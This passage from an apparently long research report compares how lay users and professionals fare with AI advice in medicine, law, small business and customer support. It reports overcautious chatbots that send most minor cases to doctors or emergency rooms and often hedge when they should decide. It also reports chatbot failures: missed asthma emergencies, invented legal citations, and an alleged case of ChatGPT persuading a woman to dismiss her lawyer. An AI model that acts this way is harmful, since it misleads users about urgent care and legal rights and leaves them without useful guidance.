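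Other experiments have found that wrong advice does mislead clinicians. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and its explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. A fall that large would have removed most of the correct answers the physicians in the skin study started with. *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (2023) cites research on mammograms in which even experienced radiologists were prone to automation bias, so medical training may reduce the risk but doesn't remove it.

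### Seeing the AI's answer first

The participants who saw the AI's answer before giving their own had no chance to form an independent view. This can cause anchoring, in which an early suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. After these participants answered, the researchers hid the AI's prediction and asked them to reconsider.

The share of deferential laypeople was about 8 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Among physicians who saw LLM explanations, the share was 19 points higher, which Columbia DBMI presents as a weak point in doctors' resistance to AI errors. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment. The researchers divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, so only about 19 saw LLM explanations in each order. In a group that small, 19 points amounts to three or four doctors. For physicians who saw only the prediction, the order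 made almost no difference.

Final accuracy was also about the same in either order, for both laypeople and physicians. Yet the preprint's abstract states that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The published version's abstract, which Stanford University reproduces, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which fits the results better.

Answering first is still a reasonable precaution, because it didn't reduce final accuracy, and Penda's AI Consult already works in much this way.

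### Ignoring correct advice

A doctor who ignored every suggestion would never follow a wrong one, so resistance to bad advice is valuable only if she also accepts good advice. When the AI showed physicians in the skin study the right diagnosis, they put it first only about 40% of the time, judging by the overall figures, though they included it among their three diagnoses at least 70% of the time. Many of them apparently kept their own answer first and added the AI's below it. This is a sensible way to handle doubt if the next step is a test that can distinguish between the diagnoses, but less so if the doctor treats the first one on her list. The doctors in the French kidney trial and the clinical officers at Penda also passed over much of the correct advice they received.

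Laypeople in the mole experiment also overruled the AI too often. Copying it every time would have raised their accuracy from 75.8% to 83.3%, and physicians who always listed its diagnosis first would have been right about 79% of the time instead of 33%. But the researchers had chosen the images so that the AI would score that high. In ordinary testing, the same classifier was right only about 48% of the time on the four main diseases in the physicians' task, so a doctor who learned to trust it during the experiment would have trusted it far too much afterwards.

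## Can a health chatbot be tested without real users?

Testing a health chatbot without real users can expose particular faults in its advice, but no such test has yet reliably predicted how people will do with the chatbot's help. The Oxford trial took nearly two months to collect its data, and a company may release a new model in less time. Automated tests are much quicker and cheaper, so developers and researchers mostly use exam questions, conversations with simulated patients, and audits based on written cases.

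### Exam questions

Bean and colleagues compared each model's exam scores with the accuracy of the participants who had used it in their study. They took MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions, and picked out the 236 that dealt with conditions from their ten scenarios. They made the comparison separately for each model and scenario, which gave 30 comparisons for naming conditions and 30 for choosing a level of care.

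The exam score was higher than the users' score in 56 of the 60 comparisons. In several, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. This gap is unsurprising because the two tasks are so different. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, which is a more serious problem for exam questions as a test. A developer who knew that a model did better on exam questions about gallstones than on those about pneumonia couldn't have predicted which scenario its users would handle better.

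Noise may explain some of this. Each scenario had only about 24 questions, so two or three lucky answers could raise a score by ten points. With more questions, the scores might show some relationship with users' results.

But exam questions look very little like patients' questions. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. The exam question describes a woman with double vision, gives her pulse, blood pressure, weight loss and thyroid size, and lists possible answers. One of the patients' questions is "How do you fix numbness?" The list of answers alone helps models a lot. When Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, removed the answer options from exam cases, the models' accuracy fell by 10 to 26 points.

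### Simulated patients

A simulated patient is an LLM instructed to play a patient. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with simulated patients in place of the human participants. Each one received a scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions as the participants had. The researchers ran ten conversations for each pairing of chatbot and scenario, or 300 in all.

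| Task | Model alone | Simulated patients | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Choosing the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients scored about 34 points lower than the models alone at identifying conditions, a little over half the drop seen with real people. They showed no drop in choosing the level of care. One likely reason is that an LLM playing a patient still has medical knowledge. It can tell which symptoms are worth mentioning and recognise a good suggestion, while many of the real participants could do neither.

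The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. A developer who saw ten successes out of ten might conclude that a scenario was safe, even though many real users would choose the wrong level of care.

A simulation that scores too high could still be useful if it showed which scenarios are hard. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model across the ten scenarios, predicting people's accuracy from the simulated patients' accuracy. If the slope of that line, called the regression coefficient, were 1, people would score 10 points higher, on average, on a scenario where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, while if it were 0, the simulated scores would not help predict people's scores.

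For the level of care, the coefficients were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, so a 10-point difference in simulated scores went with a difference of only 2 or 3 points in real ones. For conditions, the coefficients were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores were of no apparent use for predicting the real ones.

The coefficients for the level of care are slightly more encouraging than they look. Nearly all of the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, so a coefficient of 0.33 means that GPT-4o's users scored about 33 percentage points higher on scenarios where the simulated patients always succeeded than on those where they always failed. If that difference held up, simulations could help warn of hard cases. With only ten scenarios, though, the margin of error was ±0.25 for GPT-4o and larger for the other two models. The margins for conditions were also wide,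 so a modest relationship could exist there too.

### Longer simulated consultations

Newer tests use more elaborate simulated patients and let the model lead the interview. In *MEDPI* (2026), by Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, nine models played the doctor in 7,097 conversations with 366 simulated patients. Each patient had an invented medical record, a set of memories and an emotional state. After every message from the doctor, the software updated the emotional state on 27 scales, including boredom and horror. LLM judges scored the models on 105 skills.

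GPT-5 did best overall, but scored only 60% to 70% on core medical skills. All nine models did badly at differential diagnosis, which means working out which conditions could explain the symptoms. The OpenAI and Grok models also scored 20% or less on managing their questions, pacing the conversation and keeping answers concise. These faults could matter a lot to lay users, who already find it hard to pick out the important part of an answer.

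The low scores on differential diagnosis are hard to interpret. Only 24 of the 366 patients came for a diagnosis, and all 24 had anxiety or depression. The others wanted advice on screening, medicines, treatment or lifestyle. The scores therefore come either from a very narrow set of cases or from conversations in which the patient had not asked for a diagnosis.

MEDPI used LLMs as the patients, doctors and judges, and nobody checked it against real people. Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge not knowing how closely the judges agree with medical experts. The judges were Gemini models, and one of the models they tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper describes the simulated patients as lifelike because they were confused by jargon and held back when a doctor was brusque, but it doesn't compare them with actual patients.

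MedRoundsQA, by Mohamed and colleagues, has stronger checks. They turned 1,387 exam cases into structured records and asked fifteen models to diagnose each case twice, once from the full record and once by interviewing a simulated patient who knew only what the record contained. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower in the interviews. GPT-4o dropped from 67% to 32%, and the best model, Kimi K2.5, dropped from 72% to 42%.

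The models' questions were nearly always relevant, yet they drew out only 10% to 37% of the available information. Accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns of an interview. The researchers examined 943 wrong diagnoses by three of the models. In 40% of them, the model hedged or gave general advice about tests, even when it had enough information to decide, and in 30% it never asked the few most important questions.

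How the patient talked also affected the diagnosis. In one version of a heart failure case, the patient began by describing rapid weight gain and swelling, and the model asked about breathlessness when lying flat, a telling sign of the condition. In another version, the same patient talked about eating too much salt, and the model settled on a vague stomach complaint. With the clinical facts held constant, accuracy was about 7 to 8 points lower for simulated patients with the least education than for those with the most.

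Three resident physicians interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. They were right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for five of the models, and needed fewer turns. So a skilled interviewer could get much more out of the simulation than the models did. Physicians also reviewed the case records and a sample of the LLM judge's verdicts.

No real patient took part, however. Changing the LLM that played the patient moved accuracy by no more than two points, which shows only that different LLMs play patients similarly. The simulated patient also answered strictly from its record and admitted when it didn't know something, while a real patient may misremember, guess or change the subject.

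Mohamed and colleagues note that their results resemble Oxford's and propose simulation as a step before expensive human studies. That seems reasonable for testing how chatbots question patients. The finding that models ask the wrong questions fits Google's Fitbit trial, in which chatbots that interviewed real patients were more accurate than one that let the user lead. But MedRoundsQA scores only the model's diagnosis, so it can't detect accuracy lost after the chatbot has mentioned a relevant condition. In the Oxford study, people lost more accuracy at that stage than before it.

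### Where the 52% comes from

The Mount Sinai audit of ChatGPT Health got far more attention than any of these simulations, mostly for its finding that the system under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with vital signs, examination findings and test results and one without. They then varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone else had commented on the symptoms (a friend might play them down, for example) and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance. These four factors gave 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, or 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health had to answer each prompt with a single letter, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency room now.

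Half of the scenarios had one correct answer, and for the rest the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. One borderline case was a swollen calf after a long journey, much like that of the man in the opening example. The doctors accepted either the emergency room or an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health gave one of those two answers in 382 of its 384 responses to cases where both were accepted.

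The emergency room was the only correct answer in just two of the original scenarios, so the 52% comes from 64 responses about asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives a breakdown of those responses.

| Emergency | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
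| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |

The researchers added the last four emergencies during peer review, after a referee questioned how few there were. Across all six, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Both 17% and 52% depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is a good estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general. The same referee pointed out that most of the variations hardly changed the answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 independent tests.

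The asthma failure is still serious. The 36-year-old patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In one version, a blood test showed raised carbon dioxide, a sign that breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the lead author, Ashwin Ramaswamy, as saying that the system did well in textbook emergencies but struggled when the danger wasn't immediately obvious. This is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from one scenario.

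The over-triage rate also depended heavily on the information in the vignette. ChatGPT Health sent 34% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor when the vignette included test results and vital signs, and 95% when it didn't. Most people asking about a sore throat have no test results, so the higher figure is probably closer to their experience. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot sent no non-emergency patients to the emergency room, but the supplement shows that 22% of its responses about patients who could have waited a day or two sent them there.

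### The friend who says it's nothing

Comments from other people had the strongest effect of the four variations, but they made no significant difference in cases with a single correct answer. In borderline cases, the advice shifted from its baseline in 13.3% of responses with a comment and 3.3% without one. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Only three of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level that the doctors accepted, so most of the downward shifts must have been from one acceptable answer to another.

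The audit's findings on suicide alerts may be more worrying. ChatGPT Health can show an alert that directs users to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method, the alert appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained only symptoms and history, and in none when it also included vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers then tested more scenarios and found no clear pattern in when the alert appeared. It appeared in 17% of responses about patients with the highest-risk thoughts, 24% in the middle group and 6% in the lowest, so a senior author quoted in Mount Sinai's press release overstates the problem by calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

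An audit is well suited to finding a fault like this. A normal blood test shouldn't switch off a crisis message, whether or not the prompt is typical, and the developer can rerun the prompt to check whether a fix worked.

### Did the exam format cause the failures?

OpenAI objected, partly because of the audit's format, that it didn't reflect typical use. According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, and said it was still improving the system before a wider release. OpenAI also told Pulse that it updates the model continuously.

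Referees had raised the same problem before publication. In the published reviews of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, one wrote that the prompts didn't resemble what a real patient would type and suggested letting the system answer freely. The researchers kept the fixed format because it made answers easy to compare, and they didn't test any other wording. They also replied that emergencies were fair to test because OpenAI's own health benchmark, HealthBench, covers emergency referrals.

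The researchers argue that real conversations are unlikely to go better, because their vignettes were complete and well organised, but their data only partly support this. Leaving out the test results and vital signs made over-triage of minor cases much worse, but in the two original emergencies it was associated with slightly less under-triage (47% instead of 56%). The journal's editors asked for data on how people actually use ChatGPT Health, which the researchers did not have and OpenAI is better placed to provide.

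In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera published the most detailed challenge to the audit, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They object that the audit told the system to rely only on the message and to choose one letter even if it would normally ask questions. They tested five newer models on 17 scenarios and found them 6.4 points more accurate with natural, patient-style messages than with a similar exam format.

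The researchers then looked for the cause by giving each model the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats.

| Model | Emergency care, had to pick a letter | Emergency care, answered freely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

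Three of the models gave the right advice in their own words but chose the wrong letter when they had to pick one. This is strong evidence that a forced choice can create failures that a user would never see. But it doesn't explain the overall gain of 6.4 points from natural messages very well. The two Claude models gained the most (about 15 and 11 points) even though the forced choice didn't affect them here, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing even though the forced choice affected it most.

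The results with the audit's own prompts give even less support to the paper's title. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of the asthma prompt without test results, even though it still had to answer with a letter. ChatGPT Health had done so in one of 16. The format was the same, so the difference must have come from the model or the way OpenAI had set up the product. The audit's log lists a version of GPT-5 mini as the model behind ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test the product itself because it wasn't available in Australia.

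They also removed the exam instructions from two of the audit's emergency prompts. With the original wording, the five models recommended emergency care in 6 of 10 answers. When the prompt kept the patient's question but not the exam format, the two LLM judges agreed that the model had recommended emergency care in only 4 of 20 answers. When the prompt contained little more than the symptoms and history, they agreed in 1 of 20. The samples are small, but they suggest that a more natural prompt can make under-triage worse. Another version of the paper has a milder title, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, which fits the evidence better.

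The replication also supports the worry about reassuring friends more strongly than the audit did. For the asthma and ketoacidosis prompts, which both described clear emergencies, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 13 of 16 answers when nobody had commented on the symptoms and in 3 of 16 when somebody had.

The replication has its own weaknesses. LLMs wrote its 17 scenarios under a clinician's direction, and the two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models tested. Each natural message still stood alone, so the models could not use answers to follow-up questions. OpenAI's main objection therefore remains untested. A real conversation could improve or worsen the results, since the chatbot could ask about breathing but the patient might also leave it out.

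### Do newer models give better advice?

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, on 45 case descriptions that real patients had posted online. Each model classified each case ten times as needing emergency care, a doctor or self-care. Accuracy didn't rise overall with newer releases, and the best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. An earlier version of the study, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, covered 16 models and reported 78% accuracy for o1-mini.

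Of the 45 patients, 30 needed a doctor but not an emergency department, so a system that told everyone to see a doctor would have scored 67%, compared with about 63% for the average model.

GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, one of the newest models in the study, did worse still. Its error count implies an accuracy of about 52%, and all but one of its 217 errors were over-triage. At most 130 of those errors can have been in self-care cases, so it must have recommended emergency care in at least 86 of the 300 trials where the patient only needed a doctor's appointment. Some slightly older reasoning models were less cautious, and the best of them on self-care cases, o4-mini-high, got 48% right.

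The study provides little evidence about missed emergencies, because only two of its 45 cases were emergencies. That share is realistic, but two cases are too few to show whether the caution of newer models protects anyone. GPT-5 was the only model that missed either emergency, in two or three of 20 trials depending on its settings.

A chatbot's advice can also change when the same case is run again. Over ten runs, GPT-5 was right on some attempts and wrong on others in 42% of cases, according to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*. Taking the least urgent of the ten answers raised accuracy by an average of 4 points, but the researchers warn users against doing this themselves because it could hide a real emergency.

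Patients ask about more than triage. In late 2024, Draelos and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 questions about primary care, many of them common web searches. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot wrote each answer rated 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's as problematic, with Gemini and GPT-4o in between. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13% each for GPT-4o and Llama.

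The standard was demanding: an answer counted as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would write, and failing to ask a critical question was enough. Only one physician judged the answers to each question. No doctors answered the same questions for comparison, so the study can't show how often a hurried doctor would also have fallen short. All four models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

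GPT-5.3 Instant, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues added after their main study, was right on 81.5% of natural messages, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5.2, but it still did worse on the asthma case with a natural message than with the exam format. Few results have been published for models released since mid-2026. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of patients' questions about breathing problems, explains that a model's general medical knowledge is a poor guide to how safely it answers them, because it can get the background right and still give unsafe advice if it misses a warning sign.

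A model that gives better advice may also leave its users' decisions unchanged. When given the full case in the Oxford study, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. Even advice that is usually correct can fail to help. Marvin Kopka told HealthCapital that a chatbot gives people no real guidance if it recommends a doctor for almost every complaint. The man with the swollen calf would get the right advice from such a chatbot, but he might well ignore it if it had told him the same thing about his last three strains.

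## Does the gap appear outside medicine?

The gap appears in some fields and reverses in others. Among small businesses in Kenya, an AI mentor seems to have helped owners who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly. In customer support, the least experienced workers gained the most from AI. In law, both lawyers and people representing themselves have cited court cases that an AI invented, but nobody seems to have measured how much each group gains from the same tool.

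Only the legal evidence compares trained professionals with lay users. The Kenyan and customer-support studies compare stronger and weaker performers in the same occupation, so they are evidence about skill more than about professional training.

### An AI mentor for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with 640 owners of small businesses, such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. After three surveys of revenue and profit, the researchers randomly chose 322 owners to receive a GPT-4 business mentor they could message on WhatsApp. The other 318 received standard training guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. The researchers then surveyed everyone four more times over two months.

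The researchers had instructed the mentor to avoid costly or high-tech ideas and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. Owners could type a number to hear more about a suggestion. The researchers also warned owners that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to use.

The main outcome was an index of revenue and profit. The table gives the mentor's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much businesses typically differ from one another. The table's figures come from the 2024 draft, and the percentages come from the published abstract of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

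| Owners | Effect on the index | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | None detected |
| Below the median at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% worse |
| Above the median at the start | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | Over 15% better |

The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, because the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and the researchers had planned that comparison before seeing the results. The pattern is more extreme than in the invented trial B, where lay users gained a little.

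In the Oxford trial, many people left out facts that the chatbot needed, but poor questions don't seem to explain the Kenyan result. In the final online appendix, Otis and colleagues report that among owners who used the mentor, those with weaker businesses sent a median of nine messages and those with stronger businesses sent eight. Both groups received a median of 15 suggestions. The researchers also trained software to guess whether a business was a strong or weak performer, using either the owner's messages or the mentor's replies. It did no better than chance with either.

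### Which suggestions they followed

The two groups used the advice differently. After each round, owners described recent changes to their businesses. Weaker owners with the mentor were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than those without it. Stronger owners with the mentor showed no such increase and described more specific changes. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

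Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners had the judgement to choose ideas that suited their businesses, while the weaker ones followed generic advice. A price cut reduces income unless it brings in enough new customers, and an advert costs money whether or not it works.

This is plausible, but one figure in the appendix complicates it. Among owners without the mentor, 55% of the stronger ones mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of the weaker ones. The mentor therefore brought the weaker owners up to roughly the rate at which stronger owners did these things without it. Discounts and advertising may still have been a mistake for businesses with thin margins, but they can't be bad advice in general.

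The researchers didn't randomise which suggestions people followed, so they can't show that the discounts caused the losses. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks, but in the published abstract they write that differences in the questions don't appear to explain the result. Money could matter as well as judgement, since a café owner needs spare cash to buy gaming accessories.

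Familiarity with chatbots didn't clearly help. The difference in gains between owners who had used ChatGPT at least weekly before the experiment and the others was not statistically significant. According to the appendix, these frequent users made up 36% of the sample, which seems to conflict with the article's statement that 80% had never used any generative AI tool.

### People with and without a lawyer

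Laypeople seem at least as willing to act on an LLM's legal advice as on a lawyer's. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed UK residents 18 short legal problems, such as a landlord threatening to evict a tenant over a dog. Each came with advice from either GPT-4o or a lawyer, and participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it.

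Fifty people who didn't know the source rated the LLM's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. When the researchers repeated this with 78 new people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people saw who had written each answer and rated the two almost equally (7.42 and 7.30). In a third experiment, 110 people identified the source more often than chance, so laypeople can see some difference between the two.

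These ratings don't show whether the advice was right, but some of the answers differ in ways a lay reader could easily miss. In one case, a council had rejected a metal fence. GPT-4o recommended complying to avoid fines. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that the general rules don't restrict its material or colour. Stricter rules could apply if the house was a listed building or stood in a conservation area or national park. Someone who trusted GPT-4o might replace the fence without first checking, as the lawyer's answer would lead them to, whether those stricter rules applied.

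In another case, the question named a "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated the name and explained what the law prohibits. The lawyer assumed the person meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and advised on that. A lay user who misunderstands which law applies needs an advisor who will notice. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the experiments tested only one short answer to each question, so current chatbots may do better.

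Trained lawyers also fail to check what AI tells them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris business school, keeps a database of legal decisions about filings that contained AI-invented material. A typical entry, from April 2026, lists three invented cases and one misrepresented case in a filing by someone without a lawyer. DISCO (2026), a legal software company, put the worldwide total that month at 1,174 decisions. In February, a US appeals court cited the database's count of 239 cases involving American lawyers, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026).

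Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 114 of the lawyers' cases for Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology centre. She says that people representing themselves account for most of the American cases (quoted in Willison, 2025), but the balance varies by court. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases in New York State courts over a year, six of them involving people without a lawyer.

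These counts don't show which group checks less often, because nobody records how many filings each group prepares with AI. Lawyers presumably file far more documents than people who represent themselves, so their error rate may be much lower than the counts suggest. The database also misses any invented case that no judge noticed.

The 239 cases do show that legal training doesn't ensure checking. A citation is one of the easiest AI claims to verify, because a lawyer can look it up in a legal database. A lawyer who files an invented case has skipped a check she knows how to do. Someone without a lawyer may not know that an LLM can invent a case, or may find a real case and be unable to tell whether it supports the argument.

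Lawyers also have more to lose professionally. People who represent themselves aren't bound by lawyers' professional rules, although judges can still punish them for misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that American courts had fined at least 24 self-represented people for their use of AI since mid-2023, one of them more than $66,000.

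### More lawsuits, but not clearly better ones

MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that the share of US federal filings from people without a lawyer has roughly doubled since ChatGPT's release. Some research finds that AI has little effect on how their cases turn out, while other data suggest that courts dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often than others.

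These results are hard to interpret because, as *The New Pro Se* (2026) argues, AI may affect whether a person turns a grievance into a lawsuit at all. If AI encourages people with weaker claims to sue, the success rate could fall even if AI helps everyone write a better complaint. If filings doubled and the success rate stayed the same, twice as many people would win, but twice as many would also spend time and money on a case they lost.

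Something similar may be happening in business. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a study by Cao and Bhatia in which generative AI led to more new businesses, especially among founders without management experience. As with lawsuits, an increase in the number of beginners doesn't show that they do well.

A lay user can also replace an expert with AI. In March 2026, an insurer sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had settled. This is only an allegation, but comparing chatbot use with having no help would miss this kind of harm.

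AI can improve professional legal work. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a trial in which both a general reasoning model and a specialised legal research tool raised the overall quality of work on most of the tasks.

### Customer support, where novices gained most

The clearest counterexample is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines. They answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. An AI assistant suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore.

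Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was about 30% for the less skilled and less experienced, who improved in both speed and quality. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. Workers with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare workers who had it with those who didn't have it yet. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because managers chose who got the assistant first. But the company also ran a pilot with about 50 workers, assigning the assistant at random to about half of them, and the results were similar.

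The assistant ran on GPT-3, a much weaker model than the one that advised the Kenyan owners. Its developers had trained it further on the company's own support chats, labelled by outcome, with extra weight given to chats by top performers. It learned, for example, which questions skilled workers ask before they suggest a fix. If it had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion. The advice novices received therefore came mostly from skilled colleagues who had handled similar problems.

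The novices also differed from lay users in that they had some training in the product and could open internal documents that the assistant linked to. Managers gave each worker feedback once a week, and a customer could say within minutes whether a fix had worked. During software outages, workers who had used the assistant were still faster than before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it.

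A randomised experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba found a similar pattern among workers who handle returns and refunds. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that the lowest-rated workers benefited most from an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The top fifth of workers received lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem.

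The gap at Alibaba narrowed partly because the best workers got worse. They followed the assistant's suggestions less than other workers did, so the researchers suspect that it disrupted their routine of handling several chats at once. Across all workers, customers gave higher ratings on average but were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days. As with health chatbots, people's satisfaction was a poor guide to whether they had received better help.

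### When novices gain more than experts

*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers one explanation for the mixed results. In studies where weaker users gained most, the AI either supplied expertise they lacked or did a task it reliably did well. In studies where they lost, users had to decide for themselves what to accept. That second point doesn't fit customer support very well, because those workers gained even though they were also free to reject any suggestion. A better explanation is that few of the suggestions they received were bad.

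A simple calculation shows why this matters. If *q* is the share of the suggestions a person follows that turn out to be helpful, then:

*average effect = q × gain from a good suggestion − (1 − q) × loss from a bad one*

This resembles the break-even formula for the skin-disease experiments, but *q* depends on the user's choices as well as the AI's accuracy. In the invented example below, a good suggestion gains a novice 20 points and an expert 5, because the expert already knows most of what it contains. A bad suggestion loses either of them 10 points.

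| Type of advice | User | Followed suggestions that help | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all good | Novice | 95% | +18.5 |
| Nearly all good | Expert | 99% | +4.9 |
| Mixed | Novice | 30% | −1.0 |
| Mixed | Expert | 90% | +3.5 |

The novice gains more than the expert when nearly all the advice is good, because she has more to learn, but she loses when the advice is mixed because she can't pick out the good suggestions. If half of the mixed suggestions were good and she chose at random, she would still gain 5 points. For her to lose, most of the suggestions must be bad or she must tend to choose the bad ones, perhaps because they are simple, familiar and easy to carry out. Otis and colleagues think generic advice attracted the weaker Kenyan owners, though they don't know why.

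The task also has to be one the AI can do. *Verified, not generated* summarises an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. On tasks within the model's ability, AI helped the weaker consultants most. On a task beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without. The AI misled some of them even though they were all professionals.

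Quick feedback probably helps novices too. A support worker who follows a bad suggestion may find out before the chat ends. A Kenyan owner who cuts prices sees the effect only over weeks, mixed up with everything else that affects sales, and somebody who sues may wait months for a ruling. But no study here varied only the speed of feedback, so its separate effect is unknown. Compared with the Kenyan owners, the support workers also had a narrower task, better-filtered advice and regular coaching.

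A person can also be an expert in a subject without being good at using AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), people studied a technical subject with either an LLM or traditional materials. Neither their grades nor their prior knowledge predicted how much they gained from the LLM. The best predictor was their skill at getting useful answers from it, then filtering and checking them. People without this skill gained little or even did worse. Part of this result is almost true by definition, since someone who filters and checks answers well is already using the AI well. But it suggests that weekly ChatGPT use, the measure in the Kenyan experiment, may be a poor proxy for skill.

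Some studies find no difference between groups. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found little evidence that AI's effect on online sales depended on a seller's size or years on the platform.

Personal finance looks more like the Kenyan case than like customer support, because people ask open-ended questions and may not learn for years whether the advice was good. About half of the people surveyed for *AI Financial Advice* (2026) said they get financial advice from LLMs. The advice varied with users' financial knowledge and experience with AI, partly because they wrote different prompts. The models also responded differently to different groups when the prompts were otherwise identical. People with little financial knowledge may get different advice and also have trouble judging it, whereas the weaker owners in Kenya received much the same advice as the stronger ones. The study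 compared the advice with economic theory on saving and investing over a lifetime, so it can't show who ended up better off.

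## What helps lay users get more from an AI advisor?

The remedies best supported by trials with people either pass the user's account of the problem to a doctor or explain something a doctor has already written, so the lay user doesn't have to judge medical advice alone. Researchers have also made chatbots ask more questions and give less cautious advice, but they have mostly tested these changes on models, or measured how people rated the conversation instead of what they decided.

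### Asking before answering

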